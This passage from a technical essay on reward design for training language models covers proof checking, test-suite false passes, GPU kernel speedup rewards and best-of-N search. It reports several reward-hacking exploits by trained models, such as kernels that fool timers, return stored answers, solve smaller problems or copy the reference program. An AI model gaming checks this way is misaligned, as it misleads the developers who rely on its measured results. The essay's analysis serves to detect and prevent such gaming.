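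A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct. Checking the statement was much easier because it was already part of Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), before there was a proof to fit it to, and number theorists had examined it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.

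Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Several checkers then accepted it, including Lean's own kernel, con-leche and others written in different programming languages. The checkers ran on an inert copy, so any malicious instructions in the original files could not have interfered.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks on the same files. All 175,187 modules compiled. The main theorems, which include a more general form of the hypothesis, depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda checked the 1,484,729 declarations behind them and found no errors. Rubinstein's checks also confirmed a shorter, 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November.

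This is an extreme case of a rare and very valuable output with the highest possible score. Someone who distrusted all such scores would have rejected the proof of one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Accepting it was justified because there was a separate test for each way a Lean pass can mislead, and the proof passed them all.

A pass doesn't measure a theorem's value, since Lean returns the same result for a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 as it would for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis is valuable because of what it states. As the Hindustan Times explains in *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, large parts of number theory assume the generalised version, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution to the original problem.

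A pass also doesn't measure how much people can learn from a proof. The 17-million-line version and the 76,000-line version both pass. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who was excited by the result but noted that no human yet fully understood it. Rubinstein has been using AI models to help write a guide for human readers. Its second version is 265 pages long and still doesn't prove thirteen hypotheses, which it either takes from the Lean code or leaves for later.

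A developer who wants a model to work on valuable theorems therefore has to choose the right statements. Giving their proofs larger rewards may not work. Suppose a proof of an important conjecture earns 100 points and a proof of a textbook exercise earns 1. Under a KL penalty, the larger reward has the same effect as dividing β by 100 for the conjecture. If rewards are standardised within each group, the larger reward has no effect, because all the attempts in a group address the same statement and the factor of 100 cancels. The developer would then have to train on the conjecture more often, or multiply its advantages after standardising them.

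### False passes in test suites

A test suite is a much weaker check than a Lean kernel. It runs a program on a limited number of inputs, so a program that fails only on other inputs will pass. A program can also pass by exploiting how the tests work without doing the task.

How much a pass is worth depends on how hard the task is. Let q be the share of attempts that truly succeed and f the share of wrong attempts that pass. If every true success passes, Bayes' rule gives

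P(genuine given a pass) = q / (q + (1 − q)f)

Suppose 1 attempt in 10,000 is correct and 1 wrong attempt in 1,000 passes. A million attempts then include 100 correct ones and about 1,000 wrong ones that pass, so only about 9% of passes are correct. The table gives this share for other combinations of the two rates.

| Wrong attempts that pass | 1 attempt in 2 succeeds | 1 in 100 succeeds | 1 in 10,000 succeeds |
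|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% | 99.9% | 91% |

The same test suite can be excellent for easy tasks and nearly worthless for very hard ones, so a developer who measures its reliability on ordinary problems will trust it too much on the problems that matter most. The table also shows why the Riemann proof needed such thorough checks. Very few claimed proofs of famous conjectures are correct, so the rate of false passes had to be far lower than the rate of correct proofs.

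Doubt about passes on hard tasks does not justify discounting, because a genuine pass and a false one both score 1 and any transformation of the score treats them alike. Lowering the reward for all passes on hard tasks would weaken the training signal from the 100 true successes as much as the signal from the 1,000 false ones.

A stricter check can separate true successes from false passes. If a second test suite rejects 99% of the 1,000 false passes and keeps all 100 true successes, about 10 false passes remain, and the share of passes that are true successes rises from 9% to 91%. This takes little extra work because only 1,100 of the 1,000,000 attempts passed and need the second check. Even if the new tests wrongly rejected 5 of the true successes, the share would still be about 90%.

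The second check must fail in different ways from the first, which is also why people run a Lean proof through several kernels. Rerunning the same tests catches nothing new unless they behave randomly. New tests may catch little if they rest on the same misreading of the task as the old ones. Before relying on a test suite for hard problems, a developer can have experts examine a random sample of the solutions to those problems that passed. If only 9% of passes are actually correct, a sample of 100 gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that most passes are false.

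### Training with an imperfect checker

The damage that false passes do in training depends on whether they strike at random or favour particular outputs.

Take random errors first. Suppose a checker accepts any wrong answer with probability f and rejects any correct answer with probability m, independently each time. Some tests behave like this because they depend on timing. If the model's true success rate is p, its average reward is

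(1 − m)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − m − f)p

This is a straight line in p that slopes upward as long as m + f < 1. More true success then still means more reward, so the errors do not misdirect training. They have the same effect as a transformation with k = 1 − m − f. With both error rates at 10%, k is 0.8 and the effective β is 25% larger.

Random errors slow learning because they shrink the useful signal but not the noise. With both error rates at 40% and a true success rate of 50%, the signal is a fifth of its size under a perfect checker, while the noise is about the same. The developer therefore needs roughly 25 times as many attempts to estimate the direction of improvement equally well. The extra computation is expensive, but it can make up for the random errors.

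Most test suites that accept a wrong program will accept it every time, and training then rewards that program as fully as a correct one. The model can learn to produce more of these programs, so the rate of false passes depends on the model as well as the test suite.

The KL-penalised optimum is the best case. It multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, so the ratio of genuine to false passes stays the same as in the starting model. If that model succeeds on 10% of attempts and produces false passes on 0.1%, about 99% of passes are still genuine after training. In the hard case, with 0.01% true successes and 0.1% false passes, pushing the pass rate close to 100% would raise true success to about 9%. This would be a huge improvement, but the other 91% of outputs would be wrong programs that pass, and no choice of β or reward transformation would change the ratio.

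Real training can do worse than this, because a real model may be unable to reach the ideal optimum. Dymetman argues that pressure to lower β then drives the model towards a small number of passing outputs instead of the whole range. If most of the passing outputs at the start are false, the few that remain may well be false too. Training also reinforces a trick on every problem where it passes, which gives widely applicable tricks an advantage over correct solutions that may be of little use on the next problem.

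Common training methods make this worse on hard problems by giving rare passes the most weight. With eight attempts, GRPO gives a lone pass an advantage of 2.65, while each pass in a group with four passes gets 1. MaxRL divides by the group's average reward, which gives the lone pass 7. The extra weight is desirable with a sound proof checker, since the model should learn from a first success on a hard problem, but when the test suite is weak, a lone pass on a hard problem is also the pass most likely to be false.

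Developers can therefore tolerate a fairly high rate of random error, but even a very low rate of repeatable error is dangerous if true success is even rarer. Developers also need to watch the error rate during training. If the pass rate rises while the share of passes that survive a stricter check falls, the model is learning the checker's mistakes. The stricter check works best if it never supplies the reward, because a model trained on it can learn its weak points too.

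### When every attempt passes

Group standardisation has a different problem once a model gets good at its training tasks. If all eight attempts at a problem pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens when all eight fail. Transforming the reward doesn't help in either case, because equal rewards stay equal.

If each attempt passes with probability p, the chance that all eight attempts in a group get the same result is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is under 1% at a pass rate of 50%, 43% at 90%, and 92% at 99%. As the pass rate rises above 50%, the model uses a growing share of its computation on groups it learns nothing from.

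Yang and colleagues tested ways to recover a signal from such groups. They trained two small Qwen3 models on about 4,300 competition mathematics problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, reasoning and following instructions.

| Training method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.15 | 35.76 |
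| Standard GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| More random sampling | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| Adding a reward model's score | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| Counting three imaginary failures | 30.70 | 35.87 |
| Adding deliberately wrong answers | 31.53 | 41.22 |

Standard GRPO still helped a little, probably because new attempts at these problems sometimes failed. Adding wrong answers worked best. The researchers had the model itself write incorrect solutions and put two in each group of eight. The six correct answers then each get an advantage of 0.58 and the two wrong ones get −1.73, so the model has a contrast to learn from.

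Counting imaginary failures is a way to test how much of this comes from the contrast with real failures. The method adds three zeros to the group when calculating the mean and standard deviation, so all eight real answers get the same positive advantage of 0.61. This helped the smaller model but left the larger one almost three points below standard GRPO. With two zeros, the larger model ended up below where it had started. Encouraging every answer equally is evidently an unreliable substitute for comparing answers with real failures.

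Adding a reward model's score brings back the question of discounting. The total reward is the pass plus λ times the score, and a small λ seems to keep the score's influence small. In a group where every attempt passes, though, the passes cancel and so does λ:

advantage = (λ × score − λ × mean score) / (λ × standard deviation of scores) = (score − mean score) / standard deviation of scores

The reward model then determines the whole update, however small λ is, so its errors matter again, and applying a sigmoid to its scores can change the advantages. Adding the reward model's score improved both models' averages here, but the larger model did worse on one of the eight tests, the competition mathematics set AIME25, scoring 20.7 compared with 27.4 under standard GRPO.

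If some of the eight passes are false, a stricter test suite can restore the signal without any of these additions. If it rejects one of them, that answer's advantage drops from 0 to −2.65, so training now discourages the mistake.

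## GPU kernel speed: genuine and false extremes in one measure

Tests of whether a program gives the right answers don't measure its speed, which matters a great deal for kernels, the small programs that do an AI model's arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs). Developers train language models to rewrite kernels and use the speedup (the old running time divided by the new one) as the reward. This score has no fixed upper limit, and both real improvements and faulty measurements can make it very large. A discount would reduce the score in both cases, so a developer does better to check a suspicious speedup before discounting it.

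### A real 64-fold gain

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write kernels in CUDA, the programming language for Nvidia's GPUs. They used KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that each start from a working program in PyTorch, an AI library. On the type of GPU used in training, the mean speedup was 3.12 and the median was 1.42. The fastest kernels at the benchmark's three difficulty levels had speedups of 65.8, 120 and 24.9. Together they account for 27% of the sum of all 250 speedups, so the mean depends heavily on whether a few extreme results are real.

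One of the extreme results is easy to verify by hand. The task is to multiply a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, by a matrix B with N rows and M columns. The PyTorch program builds the full N × N matrix and does a standard matrix multiplication. This takes on the order of N²M multiplications, N for each of the NM numbers in the answer, and nearly all of them are by zero.

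The new kernel multiplies each row of B by the matching diagonal entry, which takes NM multiplications. If N and M were both 4,096, the count would fall from about 69 billion to 17 million. The measured speedup was 64 times, much less than the reduction in arithmetic, because the GPU still has to read B from memory and write the result.

### False gains of similar size

Early in the same project, 82 of the 250 kernels looked faster than they were because they did some of their work outside the GPU's main queue, the only one KernelBench timed. The apparent overall speedup was 18x. If that figure is the average over all 250 tasks, and the other 168 kernels averaged about 3x, the 82 false speedups averaged about 49x. A threshold that excluded most of them would also have excluded the diagonal-matrix kernel.

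Li and colleagues also found exploits in which kernels returned stored answers from earlier runs, delayed the calculation until the timer had stopped, or solved a smaller problem than the one assigned.

Nvidia researchers had similar trouble with a newer benchmark, *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), which contains 235 kernel tasks drawn from 124 AI models. When AI agents attempted the tasks, the researchers' checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common fault, in 259 kernels, was calculating at lower precision than the task required. Halving the number of bits roughly halves the data a kernel has to move, so the false gain may be only about twofold, and a discount on extreme speedups would hardly affect it.

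Real and false speedups also overlap above 1,000. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote three kernels for large language models. Early versions of one kernel appeared to reach speedups above 1,000 because they returned stored answers. The final version's speedup was 92.68. Another kernel had a reported speedup of 1,101, which has a good explanation.

That kernel selects the 2,048 most relevant tokens (words or pieces of words) from a text. If the text has 2,048 tokens or fewer, all of them should be selected, so the new kernel skips the scoring step. The PyTorch program scores them anyway. This shortcut applies to 69 of the 128 test cases, where the speedup ranges from 477 to 5,366. In the other 59 it ranges from 107 to 756. Luo and colleagues did not review the code themselves, so confidence in the result depends on this explanation and on a test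 that requires the kernel to select exactly the same tokens as the original program.

### What a large speedup is worth

The worth argument for discounting is that even a correctly measured speedup can exaggerate a kernel's value. A kernel with speedup s saves a fraction 1 − 1/s of the original running time. A twofold speedup saves 50%, a 64-fold speedup saves 98.4%, and a 640-fold speedup saves 99.8%. For a company with a fixed amount of work to run, going from 64 to 640 is worth much less than going from 1 to 2.

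If the company would use the extra speed to do more work, a kernel that runs ten times as fast may be worth ten times as much. A large gain can also reveal a method, such as scaling rows instead of multiplying matrices, that speeds up other kernels.

The speedup also depends on how slow the original program was. Luo and colleagues' token-selection kernel is 1,101 times as fast as the PyTorch version but only about 21 times as fast as the version in FlashInfer, a library of optimised kernels. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) uses the logarithm of the speedup as its reward, arguing that doubling the speed of a well-optimised kernel may be harder than making an unoptimised one 50 times as fast. But the 50-fold gain still earns 5.6 times as much reward as the twofold one. Comparing each kernel with a good existing version would correct for a slow original more directly.

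### Clipping the standardised reward

Li and colleagues dealt with outliers partly by discounting them. They standardised the rewards and clipped the result to between −1.5 and 1.5 to stop training from concentrating on a single high-scoring kernel, "whether legitimate or not".

They chose 1.5 because they consider a speedup of 1.5 over PyTorch to be significant already. But the clip applies to the number of standard deviations above the mean, which is a different quantity. Consider a group of eight kernels with these speedups:

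1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 2.0, 64

The mean is 9.14 and the standard deviation is 20.7, so the clip takes effect at a speedup of about 40. With only the first seven kernels, it would take effect at about 1.8. Capping the speedup itself at 1.5 would have been much harsher, since more than a quarter of the final CUDA-L1 kernels would have tied at the maximum.

The outlier's standardised reward is (64 − 9.14)/20.7, or about 2.65, and the clip reduces it to 1.5. If the speedup were 640 instead of 64, the standardised reward would rise only from 2.6455 to 2.6457.

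A lone outlier's standardised reward has an upper limit that depends only on the size of the group. Let z₁ to z_G be the standardised rewards of G kernels. By construction, they add up to 0 and their squares add up to G. If the outlier's reward is z, the other G − 1 rewards must add up to −z. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, and it is then z²/(G − 1). Therefore

z² + z²/(G − 1) ≤ G

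which simplifies to

z ≤ √(G − 1)

The limit is 2.65 for a group of 8, 3.87 for a group of 16 and 7.94 for a group of 64. An outlier comes close to it whenever its lead is much larger than the differences among the other kernels. Group standardisation therefore already discounts lone outliers strongly.

But it doesn't protect the other kernels in the group. In the example, the kernel with a speedup of 2.0 gets −0.34, so training discourages it almost as much as the kernel that gained nothing. Without the outlier, it would have scored 2.25. A discount before standardisation helps, as the table shows, but a clip afterwards doesn't, because by then the outlier has already raised the mean and the standard deviation.

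| Treatment of the speedups | Kernel at 1.0 | Kernel at 2.0 | Kernel at 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardise only | −0.39 | −0.34 | 2.65 |
| Standardise, then clip at 1.5 | −0.39 | −0.34 | 1.50 |
| Take logarithms, then standardise | −0.55 | −0.03 | 2.62 |
| Cap at 4, then standardise | −0.68 | 0.39 | 2.52 |

If the 64 is false, capping the speedups first at least lets the model learn from the real twofold gain. Removing the false result would be much better, because even with the cap the false kernel gets by far the largest reward and the model also learns to produce more like it.

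The clip also slows an exploit's spread only while the exploit is rare. If two of eight kernels share the same enormous false speedup and the others are about equal, the two get 1.73 each, which is still above the clip. If three share it, they get 1.29 each, which is below the clip and so unaffected by it.

Clipping may not do even that in CUDA-L1. Li and colleagues describe clipping the rewards and then standardising them within each group, as GRPO normally does. If the algorithm works in that order, the second standardisation undoes the clip for a lone outlier. In the example, it raises the outlier's reward from 1.5 back to 2.65.

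### When standardisation makes an exploit worse

Standardisation limits large leads but also enlarges small ones. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella et al., 2025) trained a model to write CUDA kernels with a reward of 0.3 for correctness plus the uncapped speedup. In early experiments, smaller models often copied the PyTorch program instead of writing a kernel. Such a copy has a speedup of about 1, but when every genuine attempt fails and scores 0, a lone copy gets the maximum standardised reward. With 16 attempts, that maximum is 3.87, the same as a real hundredfold speedup would get in its place. Baronio and colleagues blame standardisation for reinforcing these copies too strongly.

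A cap on high speedups would not have prevented this, because the false results were not high. The researchers instead switched to a stronger starting model and gave zero reward to kernels that relied on PyTorch's own operations. The final model, which makes several attempts at each task and learns from the results, raised the share of tasks with a correct kernel from 56% to 82% and the average speedup from 0.53 to 1.10, counting failed tasks as zero. Training can therefore work with uncapped speedups, although this experiment doesn't show whether a cap would have worked better.

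### A cap without group standardisation

A cap matters more when the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In *AMDKernelVault*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write kernels for AMD's GPUs and turned this division off because it had made training unstable. Without the division, the lone kernel at 64 in the earlier example would get an advantage of 54.9 on raw speedups, and one at 640 would get 559. A single faulty measurement could then dominate an update.

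Their reward gives 0.4 for a kernel that compiles, another 1.0 if it is correct, and up to 1.5 more for its speedup s:

speed reward = min(0.375 × (log₂ s)², 1.5)

The cap takes effect at a speedup of 4, where log₂ s is 2, so two kernels with speedups of 5.18 and 9.13 got the same total reward of 2.9. Below the cap, the formula is partly convex. Raising the speedup from 1 to 2 adds 0.375 to the reward, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds 0.57. The reward therefore encourages the model to look for more than a small gain, but not to go beyond a speedup of 4.

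Liu and colleagues rate their results' sensitivity to the cap as "Low", and say that the cap stabilises late training against noisy speedups above 15. They give no scores for models trained with a different cap or without one. They also report that speedups in training were typically well below the cap, in which case moving it would make little difference. The rating is therefore weak evidence about what a cap does when the model often finds large gains.

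### Experiments that favour a discount

Direct comparisons of reward formulas are better evidence for discounting. *DRTriton* (2026) trained a small language model to write kernels in Triton, another GPU programming language, with five versions of the speed reward. The table shows results on the 100 tasks in KernelBench's easiest level.

| Speed reward | Correct kernels | Correct and faster than PyTorch |
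|---|---|---|
| Speedup | 32.0% | 3.1% |
| Speedup to the power 0.75 | 30.9% | 2.1% |
| Speedup to the power 0.5 | 30.9% | 5.2% |
| Speedup to the power 0.25 | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| Logarithm of speedup | 42.3% | 18.6% |

The logarithm did best on both measures, possibly because a flatter speed reward gives correctness more weight in the total reward, which would matter for a model that got most tasks wrong. The results count how many kernels beat PyTorch, not by how much, so they can't show whether the logarithm kept the model from finding the largest speedups.

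*CUDA Agent* (2026) compared raw speedup as a reward with a reward that rises in steps as a kernel reaches set performance targets. The two rewards produced similar numbers of correct kernels, but those trained on raw speedup were substantially less optimised. The paper attributes this to noise in the measured running times. Steps hide small timing errors at every level of speed, so the result is better evidence for using coarser rewards in general than for distrusting the highest speedups.

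A discount can also leave a model with little reason to pursue speed. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, gave each correct kernel a reward of

σ(speedup − 0.8)

where σ is the sigmoid. A speedup of 1 earns 0.55, 2 earns 0.77, 4 earns 0.96 and 8 earns 0.999. Training raised the share of correct kernels from 43.7% to 77.0%, but the average speedup only from 0.73 to 0.81, measured against kernels from PyTorch's own compiler. Tehrani and colleagues give two explanations. The reward doesn't push strongly for speed, and the trained model solves more hard problems, where there is less speed to gain. Without a run using a different formula, we can't tell how much each contributed.

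### Measuring suspicious speedups again

Besides clipping, Li and colleagues measure speed carefully. They time each kernel for 30 minutes on a GPU that runs nothing else, switching between it and the PyTorch program in random order. They divide the results into seven batches, discard the kernel's result if the batches differ too much, and otherwise take the median.

Some spurious speedups still got through, so any speedup above 3x, or more than twice the previous best, is measured again on a second GPU of the same type. It is accepted only if the two results differ by less than 10%. The second GPU has to be the same type because real speedups vary between types. The largest speedup was 120x on the A100 GPUs used for training, but 368x on the newer H100.

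Unlike a discount, this check treats real and false outliers differently. A real speedup of 64 passes and keeps its full score, while a random timing error is unlikely to recur at the same size. The check also adds only modest extra work, since fewer than a quarter of the final kernels had speedups above 2.25, and even fewer would exceed 3 and need a second measurement.

A second GPU doesn't catch exploits that fool the timer the same way every time. To catch these, Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for all the GPU's queues and added checks that the kernel had produced its output before the timer stopped. When a reward jumps, a second language model also inspects the code and compares it with the most similar known exploits. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) likewise combines checks for exploits with a profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time. In one exploit it describes,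 the program contains a kernel but never runs it.

Such repairs can leave some false gains. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) corrected the benchmark's baseline and added hidden tests, then had two language models audit the kernels that passed. The audit turned up six gains that were confirmed to be false. A developer therefore needs to keep inspecting the largest speedups after fixing the known faults.

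One experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that high speedups are useful to the model once such checks are in place. Each training prompt contains two earlier kernels and their speedups as examples. The standard method picks the examples from different speed ranges and favours the faster ones. Picking them at random instead lowered the mean speedup from 3.12 to 2.14, the median from 1.42 to 1.21 and the maximum from 120 to 64.5. Part of the drop may be because random picking doesn't guarantee that the two examples differ clearly in speed.

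### Comparing with the hardware's limit

A GPU can do only so many calculations per second and move only so much data. Lin and colleagues use this to estimate the shortest possible running time for each task:

shortest time = the larger of (calculations ÷ calculations per second) and (data ÷ memory bandwidth)

One task has to move at least 126 MB of data. Nvidia's B200 GPU moves 8 TB per second, so this takes at least 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes at least 0.06 milliseconds, so the task can't finish faster than that. If the original program took 0.6 milliseconds, a speedup of more than 10 times couldn't be real, even if repeated measurements showed it.

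This is more informative than capping every task at the same speedup. A cap of 4 is far too low for a program with room for a hundredfold gain, and it lets through a false threefold gain on a program that was already close to the limit. The room for improvement varies widely in practice. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and how far its running time was from the limit. A kernel could be 10 times as fast as the original program and still take more than 10 times as long as the limit.

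A running time below the limit should lead to an investigation, not automatic rejection, because the limit can be wrong. Lin and colleagues calculate it from the sizes of the matrices, not the numbers in them, and acknowledge that it can therefore miss savings from structured data. For the diagonal matrix, a limit based on full matrix multiplication would assume N²M multiplications, so the real 64-fold gain might look physically impossible. Lin and colleagues therefore review both the kernel and the limit when a result falls below it.

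The limit also doesn't rule out false gains that stay within it. If the original program is a hundred times slower than the hardware allows, an 18-fold speedup is physically possible, so only a check of the code or the timer will show that a reported one is false.

Lin and colleagues also use the limit to calculate a score between 0 and 1:

score = (T_b − T_min) / [(T_k − T_min) + (T_b − T_min)]

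Here T_b is the running time of a baseline kernel, T_k is that of the new kernel, and T_min is the limit. If T_b is 100 and T_min is 1, a speedup of 10 scores 0.92 and a speedup of 100 scores 1, so the last tenfold gain adds only 0.08. Used as a reward, this score would be another discount. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), which describes a system of agents that search for faster kernels, rejects it as a reward because it flattens out at high speedups. The system rewards the uncapped speedup instead and shows the agents the score only as background information. A developer can likewise use the limit to decide which results to investigate without reducing the reward for real ones.

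### The missing comparison

It is still unclear whether clipping helps once the measurement is sound. Li and colleagues compare training stages and ways of choosing examples, but they report no model trained without the clip. Their mean speedup of 3.12 therefore shows that a model can find large gains with the clip in place, but not that the clip was necessary.

A direct test would train two models from the same starting point, with the repaired timer and the same checks, and clip the rewards of only one. The results would need to include the largest verified speedups as well as the median, since clipping could improve typical kernels but stop the model from producing its best ones. The clip would also need to come after group standardisation, because standardising again after the clip could cancel the difference between the two models.

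## Searches that keep only the best result

A developer who needs one fast GPU kernel can run thousands of attempts, keep the fastest and delete the rest. The quality of the deleted kernels doesn't matter, so the average attempt may be the wrong thing to improve in training. For this kind of goal, an extra point at the top of the scale should count for more than one lower down, but a discount makes it count for less.

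Suppose a safe approach always scores 0.5, while a risky one scores 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. On a single attempt, the safe approach scores twice as high on average. With eight attempts, the best safe result is still 0.5, but the expected best risky result is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 0.90. Training on the average reward would steer a model towards the safe approach.

### Training a model on one problem

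*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes TTT-Discover, a method that trains a language model on a single open problem while it tries to solve it. The model is OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b. At each of 50 steps, it writes 512 attempts, a program scores them, and training updates the model. The result is the best of the 25,600 attempts, and nobody needs the trained model afterwards. A run costs about $500.

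New attempts usually start from an earlier solution. The method favours starting points that scored well, that have already led to a very good result, or that it has rarely tried.

The training objective is

log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the measured reward and E is the average over attempts. Here β multiplies the reward and sets how strongly the best attempts dominate, so it is not the β that sets the price of a KL penalty. Dividing the objective by β gives a number between the average reward and the maximum. It is close to the average when β is small and close to the maximum when β is large. If the rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals μ + βσ²/2, so a wider spread of rewards raises it even when the average stays the same.

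In each update, an attempt gets the weight

w = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR))

and its advantage is w − 1, apart from a small KL penalty. With β at 20, rewards of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.60 get weights of about 0.30, 0.45 and 2.24. The best attempt has three-quarters of the total weight, and training discourages the other two because their weights are below 1.

### Why β has to adapt

As the model improves, further gains get smaller. Suppose the three rewards are later 0.600, 0.602 and 0.610, with gaps a tenth of their original size. With β still at 20, the weights are 0.92, 0.96 and 1.12, so the three attempts affect the update almost equally. Raising β to 200 would restore the original weights. But if β had been 200 from the start, the best attempt would have had practically all the weight, and a single lucky attempt could have determined the update. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that too large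 a β makes early training unstable.

TTT-Discover therefore sets β separately for each group of 64 attempts that share a starting point. It raises β until the KL divergence between the weights and an equal weighting reaches ln 2. Dropping half of the attempts and weighting the rest equally would give the same divergence. For the three rewards above, β is about 32 at first and about 320 later, and the weights are 0.11, 0.21 and 2.68 both times.

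The rule also limits the effect of outliers. If one attempt in a group of 64 is ahead and the other 63 tie, the leader gets about 31% of the total weight, however small or large its lead is. An equal share would be 1.6%, so TTT-Discover strongly favours the best attempt, but a huge measurement error can't determine the whole update. Under group standardisation, the size of a lone leader's lead also makes no difference.

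### What TTT-Discover found

One of the test problems was Erdős' minimum overlap problem, which dates from 1955. The task is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal sets so that the most common difference between a member of one set and a member of the other occurs as few times as possible. Mathematicians try to lower the upper bound on a constant that describes the best possible split for large n. In January 2026, TTT-Discover lowered the bound to 0.380876. The previous record, from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, was 0.380924, and the best human result was 0.380927. Anyone can check the new bound by evaluating the function the model found.

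Sampling 25,600 answers from the untrained model gave 0.380906, which also beat AlphaEvolve's bound. Repeated attempts alone therefore account for more than a third of the improvement over that bound.

TTT-Discover also wrote a kernel for TriMul, a matrix operation used in the protein-folding system AlphaFold. On an A100 GPU it ran in 2198 microseconds, compared with 4531 for the best human entry in an earlier competition. The new time comes from the competition's official leaderboard. Kernels were timed during training only on a different GPU, the H100, so a timing fault specific to the training setup is unlikely to explain the gain. The organisers warned, however, that the kernel stores some numbers at a lower precision, which is within the competition's tolerances but could cause numerical problems in a full workload.

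Every task had validity checks, and an invalid solution got a reward of zero. A kernel had to give correct answers, and a mathematical function had to satisfy the problem's constraints. These checks are especially important here because one invalid solution with a record score can dominate an update and then become the starting point for many later attempts.

The method did not always beat the best existing result. On a second autocorrelation inequality, another problem about bounding a constant, it reached 0.959, short of the record of 0.961. On a task for AMD's MI300X GPU, its kernel was not statistically significantly faster than the best human one. Running times varied considerably between machines of this type, and a different kernel was fastest on each of the three that the researchers tried. They also had to train on another type of GPU, which may also have contributed to the failure.

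TTT-Discover improved a program that removes noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells, raising its benchmark score from 0.64 to 0.71 on one dataset not used in training. But some of the steps it added directly optimise the benchmark's measure. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that a better score does not guarantee biological validity, and an outside reviewer asked for tests on real biological tasks.

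### How much the exponential weights contribute

To find out which parts of the method matter, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran variants on the TriMul task, giving each the same number of attempts. The table shows the running time of each variant's best kernel on an H100, in microseconds. The best human entry took 1371.

| Training objective | Starting point | Best time |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, adaptive β | Earlier solutions | 1203 |
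| Exponential, β fixed at 2 | Earlier solutions | 1484 |
| Average reward | Earlier solutions | 1986 |
| No training | Earlier solutions | 2061 |
| Exponential, adaptive β | From scratch | 5274 |
| Average reward | From scratch | 5329 |
| No training | From scratch | 5352 |

When attempts built on earlier solutions, training on the average reward cut the best time by only 4% compared with no training, while the exponential objective with an adaptive β cut it by 42%. Only the objective differed between those runs, which is good evidence that it matters. But when every attempt started from scratch, the same objective cut the best time by less than 2%, so it seems to need good solutions to build on.

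The comparison covers one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might help the weaker variants. A fixed β better suited to the task could narrow the gap with the adaptive one. In later work, *HarnessTTT* (2026) also got better results from an objective that emphasises the maximum than from standard GRPO. It trains a model that proposes changes to the search procedure and leaves the model that writes the solutions unchanged.

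*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison between TTT-Discover and plain sampling with two smaller models, averaging three runs for each result. TTT-Discover beat the best of 25,600 samples on all six of the paper's mathematical tasks with both models.

The amount of training that helps may depend on the task. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that one or two training steps were best for a set of kernel tasks where most attempts already get informative rewards. It used plain GRPO with 320 attempts, so it doesn't test TTT-Discover's objective. It criticises TTT-Discover for having no best-of-N comparison at matched compute. Yuksekgonul and colleagues do report a best-of-N comparison with the same number of attempts, although the training updates take extra computation.

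### The loss of variety

Weighting the best attempts heavily can make a search too narrow. If one approach gives good results early, training makes the model use it more often, and the model may stop trying a slower but better approach before that approach produces good results.

Riaz, Umer and colleagues (*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, 2026) observed this in small runs of TTT-Discover on four mathematical problems. By the end, 82% to 93% of the correct attempts used the same family of algorithm. They attribute this convergence to training on average reward, but their baseline used TTT-Discover's exponential weights, so those weights evidently don't prevent it. Their remedy trains five variants of the model and adds a bonus where the variants disagree about what to write next. It raised the best reward on three of the four problems and lowered it very slightly on the other.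 Each result comes from a single run of six steps with 64 attempts per step.

CURIO instead adds a bonus for text that is hard to predict from the model's internal state. It improved on TTT-Discover in five of the six mathematical tasks and tied on the sixth. With the largest model, the Erdős bound improved from 0.380918 to 0.380880, and the score on a matrix-construction task rose from 0.785 to 0.928. Feng and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied, so the small Erdős gain is harder to interpret than the larger matrix gain. The strongest bonus they tried did worse than no bonus on some tasks.

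Both methods keep the exponential weights and add something that encourages variety. A third result suggests that rewarding only new best scores can be too strict. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) compared several rewards on three tasks, with scores scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the best human result is 1. A reward apparently given only for a new best score led to an average of 0.29, while rewarding every score at or above the 70th percentile led to 1.03. The second version also penalised poor attempts, so the lower threshold may not explain the whole difference. But new best scores are rare, and a model that is almost never rewarded has little to learn from.

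Other researchers have changed which model is trained. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that suggests high-level changes, while a larger, fixed model writes the solutions. The search then needs less compute, but this does not settle how sharply the reward should rise among the highest-scoring solutions.

### Preparing a model for best-of-N

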